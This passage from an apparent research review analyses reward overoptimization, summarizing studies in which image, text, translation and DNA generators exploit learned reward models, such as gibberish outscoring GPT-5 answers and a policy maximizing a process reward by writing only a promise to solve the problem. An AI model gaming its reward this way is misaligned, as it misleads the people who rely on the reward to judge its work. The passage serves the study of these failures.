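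After ten minutes of this, the average LAION aesthetics score had risen from 5.37 to 10.68, above the maximum of 10 in the ratings used to train the predictor. AlignProp, which trains the weights by reward backpropagation, reached 8.94 after about 12 hours of training, and the policy gradient method of Black and colleagues reached 7.18 after about 56 hours. Fixing the generator's weights is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appeared from the searches over starting noise. Tang and colleagues found that optimization was much faster when they controlled the noise at every step than when they controlled only the starting noise.

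They distinguish two failures. In one, an undertrained reward model gives high scores to images "barely distinguishable" from ordinary ones, which is close to an adversarial example. Their own experiments concern the other, in which the generator produces images outside its normal range. For example, they asked for a black duck and rewarded average pixel brightness. After 50 steps the duck was white. The reward measured brightness correctly, so this is not reward hacking in the strict sense. The search had reached input noise that the generator would almost never receive by chance, and the generator had stopped following the prompt.

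Tang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing whether the noise still looks random. They cut z into m short pieces of k numbers each and check that the pieces average out to about zero and are uncorrelated. For real random noise, the chance that the average is longer than M is less than

2e^(−mM²/(2k))

A similar bound covers the correlations. To penalize unlikely noise, the method adds the logarithms of both bounds to the reward, averaged over many random shufflings of z. At the same brightness, images from the penalized search matched their prompts better than those from the unpenalized search. With the aesthetics score as the reward, the penalty stopped HPS and PickScore from falling and hardly slowed the search. Without the penalty, the noise became unusual much more slowly under this reward than in the brightness test. Human raters did not judge these images, so it is unclear how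 much of the rise to 10.68 was real improvement.

They also tried searching without the reward model's gradient. In one method, they added random noise to the finished image and measured how the score changed. This worked badly for the aesthetics score because the reward model was scoring noisy images unlike its training data. They got better results by changing the generator's noise slightly and multiplying the difference in score by the difference between the two images. McAllister and colleagues later used the same product for training. Searching with the true gradient still took far fewer steps.

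With ImageReward, searching over pixels produced artifacts, while searching over a generator's input noise usually kept the images plausible. Both searches have roughly the same number of dimensions, so dimensionality can't explain the difference. It matters more whether the search has to go through a generator to make the image, and whether training can change that generator. When it can, as in ordinary reward training, the exploits can include repeated styles and templates as well as the high-frequency noise that Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues saw.

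### Making the reward less sensitive

Kim and Sim tested the adversarial account by changing how training uses the reward. They first needed a measure of how sensitive the reward is, which they call reward sharpness. It is the average, over images x, of

r(x) − min r(x + ε)

where the minimum covers every change ε shorter than a small length ρ. A sharp reward falls steeply when someone makes the worst possible small change to the image. Finding the exact minimum would take a separate search for each image, so Kim and Sim take one step against the gradient instead:

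sharpness ≈ average of r(x) − r(x − ρ · ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖)

The double bars stand for Euclidean length. For very small ρ, the result is ρ times the length of the gradient. The definition measures how far the reward can fall, but over such short distances the reward can rise about as much, so a sharp reward is also easy to raise.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 by reward backpropagation against HPSv2 and recorded the sharpness during training. They also scored the images with two reward models not used in the training. As sharpness rose, both scores tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward.

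This is weaker evidence than it looks. All the points come from one training run, and any quantity that rises during a run will correlate negatively with any quantity that falls. Sharpness might harm quality, or both might change with training time. Comparing several runs at the same step would help separate these explanations. Kim and Sim also say they chose the one-step estimate because it correlated best with performance on the other scores. A measure chosen that way tends to show a stronger correlation than one fixed in advance.

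Their training method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), replaces an image's reward with the lowest reward among nearby images. It uses the worst-case shifts in the image and the weights described earlier, each of length 0.01. The optimizer computes an update to raise the reward with both shifts in place, then applies it to the original weights. RSA-FT leaves the reward model unchanged, which avoids the difficulty of retraining it on attacked images.

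To first order, the image shift makes the optimizer maximize

r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖

so an image loses reward if it got its score in a place where the reward is steep. This penalty works only if the steepness varies from image to image. If the reward rose at the same rate everywhere, as the simplest version of the linear argument assumes, every image would lose the same amount and training would go in the same direction as before. RSA-FT can therefore steer a generator away from steep places in the reward, but it cannot remove a long, even slope.

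Kim and Sim added the method to four kinds of reward backpropagation. DRaFT-LV sends the gradient through only the last denoising step, while AlignProp sends it through a random number of final steps. ReFL and DRTune skip some of the steps. The scores below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPD, the set of test prompts that comes with HPSv2.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 (the proxy), alone | HPSv2.1, with RSA-FT | PickScore, alone | PickScore, with RSA-FT |
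|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

Every score in the table went up with RSA-FT. AlignProp improved by far the most, and its ImageReward score rose from 0.032 to 0.528. Kim and Sim also report fewer malformed body parts and less distortion in text.

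The proxy reward rose along with the other scores, which is not what one would expect if RSA-FT had simply stopped reward hacking. Stopping a generator from exploiting the reward model would be expected to lower the proxy reward, or at least hold it steady, while the other scores recovered. AlignProp alone had hardly raised the proxy reward above the untrained level of 23.57, while ReFL and DRTune reached about 35 from the same start. AlignProp's main problem may have been unstable training, since it often sends gradients back through many denoising steps, where Clark and colleagues saw gradients explode. AlignProp was also the only method that lowered PickScore on these prompts. At least by these scores, the other methods showed little hacking for RSA-FT to correct.

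Testing the image and weight shifts separately gives a little more evidence. With AlignProp, the image shift alone brought HPSv2.1 to 30.98, the weight shift alone to 31.56, and both together to 32.02. Either shift alone gave most of the combined gain. The weight shift comes from a general technique for adapting networks to new data, so its success is weaker evidence about adversarial examples than the image shift's success. With DRTune, the image shift alone raised HPSv2.1 only from 34.93 to 35.09 and slightly lowered PickScore.

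The image shift is also puzzlingly small. A change of total length 0.01, spread evenly over the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 image, moves each value by about 0.00001. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is hundreds of times smaller than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The reward's gradient would have to change direction very quickly for so small a shift to matter. That is possible in a sharp reward, but Kim and Sim did not compare their shift with a random one of the same length, which would have tested whether the effect depends on shifting the image in the worst direction. They mention averaging over random changes as an alternative for later work.

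Other results are mixed. Adding RSA-FT to ReFL kept the images closer to those of the reference model, lowering the FID between them from 76.36 to 48.70, and still raised the reward. Adding it to DRTune slightly increased the distance, from 88.82 to 92.92. On FLUX.1-dev, a much larger generator, the gains in HPSv2.1 were only 0.16 for ReFL and 0.26 for DRTune. Kim and Sim chose the length of the image shift by comparing scores on the HPD test prompts, using DRTune with Stable Diffusion 3. A length of 0.01 gave an HPSv2.1 of 31.50, while 0.1 gave 31.20 and 0.001 gave 31.29, no better than the 31.31 for DRTune alone.

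All of these scores come from reward models, which only approximate human judgment. HPSv2 and PickScore both start from CLIP, so a generator could raise both scores by exploiting a feature the two models share. ImageReward is a better check because it starts from a different network, and its large rise with AlignProp is encouraging. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but they say the study is too small for firm conclusions.

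### Which parts of the analogy hold

The analogy with adversarial examples is strongest for the reward model itself. Learned image scores respond to changes that people can't see, one pattern can raise the scores of many pictures, and a search over pixels finds such patterns easily. Training a generator favors patterns that work across many pictures but does nothing to keep them faint, so a visible texture may well have started as an adversarial pattern.

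The comparison with adversarial examples is much less convincing for missing backgrounds and extra limbs. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found more severe reward hacking with rewards that check definite requirements, such as whether the requested objects are present, than with human-preference rewards. Generators trained on the requirement-checking rewards simplified or dropped the background and repeated structures that the reward favoured. A reward that checks only for objects does not score the background, so a generator can drop it without exploiting any hidden sensitivity in the reward network. The warped objects that Janus-Pro generated from discrete tokens could have the same explanation.

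The defences tested by Gushchin and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether an exploit that uses texture or colour is adversarial. Flipping an attacked image, or saving it as a JPEG, cut the false shift in its score from 60% of the range to about 10% when the attacker had not planned for the defence. Strong saturation or a repeated template would survive both operations. Developers could therefore flip or recompress a trained generator's images and score them again. If most of the gain in proxy reward disappears while the scores of ordinary images stay the same, the generator has probably learned an adversarial pattern. If the gain remains, the reward model is more likely overvaluing something that people can see, although an adversarial pattern trained on enough different images might also survive a flip.

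## Whether discrete text protects the reward once the search is strong

Text is made of discrete tokens, which could protect a reward model in three ways. An optimizer can't change a text by less than a whole token, can't compute an exact gradient through the choice of a token, and can't hide an edit, because a reader sees every word. Keeping the best of a few samples barely tests these protections, but stronger searches have overcome each of them in at least some kinds of discrete data.

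### Edits that keep the meaning

In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) looked for adversarial examples in text, DNA and other discrete data. They replaced symbols in an input, without changing its meaning, until a classifier gave the wrong answer.

Discrete data can contain hidden edits, which make no difference to what people care about, as long as the data has some redundancy. DNA is the clearest example. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, called codons, each of which stands for one building block of a protein. Several codons can stand for the same block, so swapping one for another leaves the protein unchanged. Kuleshov and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real stretches of mouse genes from versions with half of the letters scrambled. One classifier, a network that reads the sequence letter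 by letter, got 94.6% right on the original test data, but 8.9% after swaps that changed about a tenth of the letters and none of the proteins.

Ordinary text has less redundancy, but it has some. A similar network classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 94.7% accuracy, which fell to 33.2% when near-synonyms replaced about a tenth of the words. Random replacements left it at 94.5%. Human readers classified altered texts about as accurately as the originals and rated the writing about as highly. Someone who compared the two versions would see every change, but people judging a trained generator's output have no original to compare it with.

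Kuleshov and colleagues give two explanations for these failures. One involves the embedding, the list of numbers into which a network converts each token. The network is continuous after that conversion, so swapping a token to move the embedding in a harmful direction acts much like changing pixels, except that a swap can only produce the embeddings of real tokens. When they trained the gene classifier to resist small changes to its embeddings, its accuracy on altered sequences rose from 8.9% to 33.9%. This suggests that the embedding accounts for part of the weakness, though much of it remained.

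The other explanation applies only to discrete data. In a large vocabulary, some neutral words will turn up more often in one class purely by chance. If "definitely" happens to appear more often in positive reviews and "certainly" doesn't, a classifier may learn to treat the first as praise, and an attacker can then swap one for the other. Suppose a neutral word should appear n₁ times in the positive reviews and n₀ times in the negative ones. The logarithm of the ratio between its observed frequencies then varies around zero with a variance of about

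σ² ≈ 1/n₁ + 1/n₀

and among V such words, the expected number whose log-ratio exceeds a threshold γ is

V × (1 − Φ(γ/σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With 50 expected appearances in each class, σ is 0.2, and about 2.1% of neutral words will look at least 1.5 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In a vocabulary with 20,000 such words, that makes about 430 misleading words. With only 5 expected appearances in each class, the share is roughly a quarter.

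A reward model trained on human choices could learn the same kind of accidental association. The calculation suggests that the most misleading associations would be with rare tokens, which a fluent language model seldom writes.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for high-scoring text outside ordinary language. They used GRPO to train a language model to raise a reward model's score, and stripped the language model's output of linguistic meaning before the reward model scored it. The training used only the scores and had no KL penalty. They tested two versions of this set-up on two reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter text reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the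 same 100 prompts.

| Text scored | Llama-based reward model: mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5 | Qwen-based reward model: mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimized gibberish, version 1 | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, version 2 | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

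If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 26 points corresponds to predicted odds of over 100 billion to one that people prefer the gibberish. The random tokens serve as a control, ruling out the explanation that the reward models give high scores to anything unfamiliar. Before training, the output in version 2 averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based reward model and beat GPT-5 about 1% of the time, so the optimizer had to find the particular patterns that scored well.

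This experiment had discrete outputs and an optimizer that saw only scores. Both the continuity view and the gradient view predict light exploitation under these conditions, but the exploitation was extreme. An optimizer can therefore exploit a severe flaw in a reward model without continuous outputs or gradients. A high benchmark rank also offers little protection, presumably because benchmarks test reward models on ordinary answers.

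The score rose sharply at the end of the response, whereas in the linear argument for images the gain builds up from many tiny changes. In version 1, the Llama-based model gave the first 1,792 tokens of a response about 7 points on average, well below the scores of GPT-5's answers. Adding the last 256 tokens raised the score above 30. The training had scored only complete responses, so it did not reward early parts for scoring well by themselves. Still, an exploit that works only as a whole is harder to reach by gradual improvement than one in which every small change helps.

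The experiment was also unusual in that its set-up put the language model's output outside ordinary language from the first step. Zhang, Huo and colleagues did not report a run in which the same optimizer started from readable text. Such a run would show whether ordinary training is likely to lead to the same result.

### Token strings that rescue wrong solutions

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution, usually to a mathematics problem, instead of only the finished answer. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used the gradients of three such models to search for a string of tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. They searched using eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and tested the strings on eight solutions to problems from the following year. On those new problems, the average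 rewards were:

| Process reward model | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The smallest model failed badly. One 100-token string tripled its reward on problems not used in the search, much as a single pattern can raise the scores of many pictures. Random strings did not have this effect, but strings close to the optimized one also scored well, so the flaw was fairly broad. The larger Skywork model's reward changed only slightly. The Qwen model's reward rose by 0.02 with one added token and fell with the longer strings.

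Tiwari and colleagues also ran a continuous version of the search on the smallest model. The optimizer could add one list of numbers, the same length as a token's embedding, that didn't have to match any real token. They report that this list raised the average reward substantially, while a single real token raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289 on the solutions used in the search. As in Fort's comparison of tokens with activations, continuous control was much stronger at one position, and an attacker limited to tokens could compensate by using more positions.

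The Qwen model's apparent resistance may be due to a failure of the search. Adding 100 optimized tokens lowered its reward from 0.658 to 0.437 even on the solutions used in the search, and the same reward model was very easy to exploit by other means. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model resists because a solution's reward is the score of its worst step, which makes it hard to raise the total by improving one part.

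### What ordinary training finds

In a separate experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the AIME problems with standard GRPO and ordinary readable output. With the Qwen model as the reward, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write only an opening line promising to work through the problem step by step. The line contains no mathematical error, so a reward based on locating the first wrong step does not penalize it.

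With the smallest Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8 as the language model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions, while accuracy never exceeded 3% or 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing the trained model's solutions lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The drop is unlikely to be a general effect of rephrasing, because rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. Accuracy had little room to fall in this run because such a small language model can solve hardly any AIME problems to begin with.

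An older example comes from machine translation. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on several automatic quality metrics. One of these, BLEURT, is a neural network that learned from human ratings to score a translation by comparing it with a reference translation. For each source sentence, the translation model produced 12 candidates, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely without using the metric's gradient.

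When Yan and colleagues trained an English-to-German model this way, its average BLEURT score rose by 15% while its scores on all the other metrics collapsed. The model had begun to translate unrelated sentences into the same clumsy praise of a hotel's location and staff. Two nearly identical versions of this text made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the hotel text a score of 0.87 when the correct translation was "123", and 0.83 when the correct translation was a wish for sunshine.

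The exploit came from the training data. The translation examples included many hotel reviews, so the model already readily produced such sentences, and BLEURT was trained partly on data from the same source. The optimizer didn't have to search through gibberish to find a flaw in the metric, because there was one close to the text the model already produced.

Training on BARTScore, a metric based on the probability that another language model assigns to a text, led to endless repetition of simple words. COMET and UniTE, two other learned metrics, did not cause this collapse. BLEURT worked tolerably for translation into English. All of these runs produced text, so the differences must come from the metrics, the data and how well the two matched.

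Yan and colleagues prevented the collapse either by continuing to train partly on human translations or by adding a second metric to the reward. They measured the variety of the output by its entropy, which would be 11.55 bits if all 3,003 translations were different. Training on BLEURT alone reduced the entropy to 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 sentences used equally often, and adding a second metric brought it back to 11.55. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they kept training an image model on ordinary captioned pictures.

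### Backpropagation through a softened choice

None of these training runs used the reward's gradient. Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) used it in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* to train generators of DNA and protein sequences with a method called DRAKES. A discrete diffusion model starts with a fully masked sequence and fills in the symbols over many steps. DRAKES sends the reward's gradient back through those choices using Gumbel-softmax, the softening that DiffRO uses for speech.

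There is an exact way to draw a token i with probability pᵢ. Give every token a fresh random number Gᵢ from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and pick the token with the largest value of log pᵢ + Gᵢ. Picking the largest value is what blocks the gradient. Gumbel-softmax replaces the pick with a set of weights:

weight of token i = e^((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / (sum of e^((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ) over all tokens j)

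The temperature τ controls how evenly the weight is spread across tokens. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and 0.5 apart, their weights are about 62% and 38% at a temperature of 1, and 99.3% and 0.7% at a temperature of 0.1. The weights change smoothly with the generator's probabilities, so the chain rule works again. Tokens that the generator did not choose also get some weight, so the gradient can indicate that one of them would have scored better, which a single score for the finished sequence can't do.

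In the DNA task, the generator produced 200-letter sequences meant to increase gene activity in a type of human liver cell. The reward model was a network trained on measurements of such sequences. A second network, trained on different chromosomes, predicted the generated sequences' activity, and an independent classifier predicted whether the DNA would be accessible in those cells, as active sequences should be. In the protein task, the generator had to produce a sequence that would fold into a given shape, and the reward was the protein's predicted stability. Wang, Uehara and colleagues ran both tasks with and without a KL penalty.

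| | Before reward training | DRAKES without the KL penalty | DRAKES with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA: activity predicted by the second network | 0.17 | 6.44 | 5.61 |
| DNA: judged accessible | 1.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| DNA: similarity to the most active natural sequences (correlation) | −0.06 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Protein: predicted to be more stable than the natural version | 36.6% | 100% | 86.4% |
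| Protein: predicted to fold into the right shape | 90.9% | 34.1% | 91.8% |
| Protein: both | 34.4% | 34.1% | 78.6% |

The protein results are a clear case of overoptimization with discrete outputs. After training without the penalty, every sequence looked stable, but about two thirds would not fold into the required shape, so the share that met both requirements was no higher than before training. Training with the penalty more than doubled that share.

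The DNA results are milder. Removing the penalty raised predicted activity and lowered accessibility by ten percentage points, though accessibility remained far above its starting level of 1.5%. The second network did not reveal the problem, since it gave the sequences from the unpenalized run the higher score. Wang, Uehara and colleagues attribute this to similar stretches of DNA on different chromosomes, which would give the two networks some of the same errors. All of these measurements come from computer models, and the sequences were not tested in a laboratory.

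The gradient view predicts damage of this kind, but the experiments did not include a run that used the same reward's scores without its gradient. Other results on the DNA task are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) used reinforcement learning with the same team's reward model and reports both the highest reward and the most natural sequences, judged by likelihood, in its comparison, which would fit the gradient view. But *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) kept the generator's weights fixed, steered it with the reward's gradient, and beat DRAKES on both predicted activity and the accessibility check. So using the gradient directly does not necessarily worsen the independent measure.

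It is also unclear how far results from DNA carry over to language. DNA has four letters and proteins have 20 building blocks, so a generator tries nearly every option at every position by sampling, but a language model chooses among some 50,000 tokens and never tries most of them. Wang, Uehara and colleagues ran a small test on language, using DRAKES to train a generator to write 20-token texts that a classifier would rate as less toxic. The average score rose from 7.00 to 10.04, higher than with the other methods they tried. They measured only the toxicity score, so we can't tell whether the texts became worse in other ways.

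### Steering a language model with the gradient

Lin and Zhang's gradient-guided method, which showed less overoptimization than best-of-n, used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as its main reward model. The same model scored gibberish far above GPT-5's answers, but it worked well as a guide to fluent text. On difficult exam questions, using its gradient raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 44.1% to 54.0%, and using it to pick the best of 64 answers raised accuracy to 52.5%. A reward model can have serious flaws and still be useful if the search stays among texts it scores reliably.

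Lin and Zhang also tested their method without the gradient, choosing among ordinary continuations instead. Accuracy on the exam questions was about one point lower. The difference was larger in a safety test, where attackers trying to trick the language model into answering harmful requests succeeded 38% of the time without the gradient and 26% with it. The gradient therefore improved the outcomes people wanted in these tests, not only the proxy reward.

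An earlier method, SEA, uses the gradient more freely by adjusting the language model's scores for all next tokens. Lin and Zhang found that it often produced incoherent text. With the 8-billion-parameter model, SEA raised exam accuracy to 49.9% but lowered a helpfulness rating from 8.03 to 7.34. With a smaller language model and a weaker reward model, it lowered exam accuracy from 39.5% to 30.7%. Their method, which inserts only real tokens, avoided most of this harm.

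### How often training would reach these flaws

The gibberish results show that text reward models are not robust, but ordinary training would have great difficulty reaching such text. Suppose an exploit is a string of 100 tokens, and a fluent language model gives each token a probability of 1 in 10,000. The whole string has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, so the generator would never produce it by chance, and policy gradient training would have nothing to reinforce. A generator that always wrote this string would have a KL divergence of about 921 nats from the reference model, compared with 5.9 nats for keeping the best of 1,000 samples. Even a weak KL penalty would strongly discourage so large a change.

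This argument assumes that the exploit raises the score only when it is complete. If parts of it already raise the score, training can build it gradually, making each part more common before adding the next. The hotel sentence didn't need to be built this way because it resembled text the translation model had already learned. Text training therefore does find exploits, and they tend to be readable, such as empty promises, confident but wrong reasoning, and praise for a hotel. They resemble an image generator's missing backgrounds more than an invisible pattern in pixels.

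These experiments don't show whether image training reaches flaws in the reward more often than text training does. Text developers commonly penalize KL divergence, while several of the image experiments left the penalty out. The reward models, the starting generators and the amount of training also differ, so a count of published failures would reflect all of these choices as well as the type of output.

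A direct test would use the same reward, data and optimizer on a discrete and a continuous version of one generator. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, come closest. They compared policy gradients with reward backpropagation on Stable Diffusion and also on a discrete DNA generator. For images, they trained on the LAION aesthetics score and used ImageReward, which played no part in the training, as a check:

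| Training method | LAION aesthetics (the proxy) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.40 | 0.90 |
| Policy gradient | 6.83 | 0.27 |
| Reward backpropagation | 7.22 | 0.19 |

Both methods did similar damage, even though Lee and colleagues took the figures from the last checkpoint before each run clearly went wrong. ImageReward varied so much between the three runs of each method that the difference between 0.27 and 0.19 means little. On DNA, Lee and colleagues' own method balanced reward and naturalness better than either of these methods. But the DNA generator had a different reward, data and quality measures, so we can't tell from these results whether the same amount of optimization harms images more than DNA. Hong and colleagues' experiments with Janus-Pro used an image reward and discrete tokens, but didn't include a matching continuous model for comparison.

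An experiment could compare two image generators that share one decoder. One generator would give the decoder any numbers, and the other would choose from a fixed set of codes. Researchers would train both on the same pictures until they were equally good, then train both against the same reward model and ask people to compare the results at equal proxy reward. They would run the reward training once with scores alone and once with the reward's gradient, using a continuous approximation for the discrete codes. If continuity is the cause, the continuous generator's images should look worse in both rounds. If gradient access is the cause, the two generators' images should look about equally good with scores alone, and both should get worse with the gradient. If weak reward models are the cause, the type of output and access to the gradient should not matter much, but a better reward model should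 improve all four runs.

Even the results of this test might not apply to text, because replacing one image code may barely alter a picture. Checking that would require a second pair of generators that write text, one picking words directly and the other producing embeddings and rounding them to words at the end.

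## The overoptimization curves found in language models

A comparison at equal proxy reward shows only one point in a training run. To see how quality changes over the whole run, researchers plot the gold reward against the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that these plots follow two simple equations for language models.

### The experiment behind the curves

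Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers to a wide range of instructions. In most runs, the language model being optimized had 1.2 billion parameters. It wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, and the 6-billion-parameter gold model scored both answers in each pair to determine which was preferred. They trained the proxies, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and tested them on the rest. They then raised each proxy's score using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, a policy gradient method. They used no KL penalty in the main runs. They set the starting model's average reward to zero and scaled the gold reward so that one unit is one standard deviation.

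This design measures only the gap between a proxy and the gold model. The two models share an architecture and may share flaws, and the gold model itself only approximates human judgement. Leo Gao, posting as leogao in a forum discussion of the paper, wrote that the mismatch between labels and what people really want plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty in choosing the right objective.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for single prompts are erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest score from a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

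### Two equations and their peaks

If R is the average gain in gold reward, the equations are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Each method has its own fitted values of a and b, which may depend on the reward model and its training data. In both equations, increasing a raises the gain at a given distance, while increasing b makes the gain start to fall at a smaller distance.

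For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward peaks at R = a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). At that point a − b·log d equals b, so the peak is R = b·d. The gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

Here is an example with invented coefficients:

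| | Best-of-n, a = 1, b = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, a = 0.6, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats (n ≈ 1,400) | 54.6 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 5 (n ≈ 200 billion) | 20.1 |
| Distance at the peak if b falls to 0.15 | 3.3 | 20.1 |
| Gold reward at the peak if b falls to 0.15 | 1.67 | 3.01 |

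Best-of-n would need an impossible number of samples to lose all of its gain, whereas a reinforcement learning run can keep training. The location of the reinforcement learning peak is also far more sensitive to b, because b appears inside an exponential. A small error in the fitted coefficients can therefore put the predicted peak far from the true one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n equation after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the equation predicted the new results well. They had made this prediction in advance, although using 60 times as many samples extended the distance by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the equation to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest. This test is weaker because they had already seen the full curves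 when they chose the equation.

The reinforcement learning equation cannot be right for very small d, since its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this but made the extrapolations much worse. Gao and colleagues also tried

R = d(a − b·d^γ)

With γ = 1, this is the best-of-n equation. The best fits for reinforcement learning had a small γ, for which d^γ is close to 1 + γ·log d, and substituting this gives the logarithmic form again. The two equations can therefore be seen as members of one family, in which the gain shrinks more gradually under reinforcement learning.

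### What changes the coefficients

Larger reward models had a smaller b under both methods, and each tenfold increase in parameters lowered b by about the same amount. Under reinforcement learning, the reward model's size hardly affected a, so nearly all of the benefit of a larger reward model came from the smaller b. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in b as a steady improvement in robustness.

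More training data also improved the reward models, but "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no simple rule for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely helped, while training on 8,000 different ones helped more.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a rule for data using newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, based on Qwen3 language models, had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and kept the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold reward along each curve grew in a straight line with

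√(log M)

For the smallest proxy, growth in line with √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only 40%. In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the KL divergence worth allowing grows only with log M, and optimizing beyond that risks overoptimization.

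Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. Later results suggest that held-out accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using other Qwen3 models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold model. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story writers reached a higher peak gold score when trained with judges that answered directly. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold judge answered directly too, which may have favoured the direct judges. A high gold score did not guarantee good writing.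 In one of these runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

The size of the language model being optimized had little effect on overoptimization in the original experiments. A 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. To explain why the larger model did not exploit the proxy sooner, Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger model may only be better at imitating human-written answers, without putting more pressure on the reward model.

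Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Raychev and colleagues found a different pattern. With judges that reasoned, their 8-billion-parameter model peaked at around step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter model at around step 320, while two smaller models peaked near the end of the 460 steps. With judges that answered directly, larger models reached higher gold scores. The timing of the peaks is measured in training steps, so the largest model may have peaked earliest because it moved further with each step.

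Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as training proceeds. If they do this in k equal rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and the coefficients stay the same, adding up the rounds gives

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra gain is b·d·log k, which grows by less with each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining and found that overoptimization shrank from round to round, with improvements levelling off after the third.

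### Why KL divergence cannot compare optimizers

Best-of-n picks among answers the reference model already produces, and its KL divergence grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts where the last one ended, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore reached its peak, and overoptimized, at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n.

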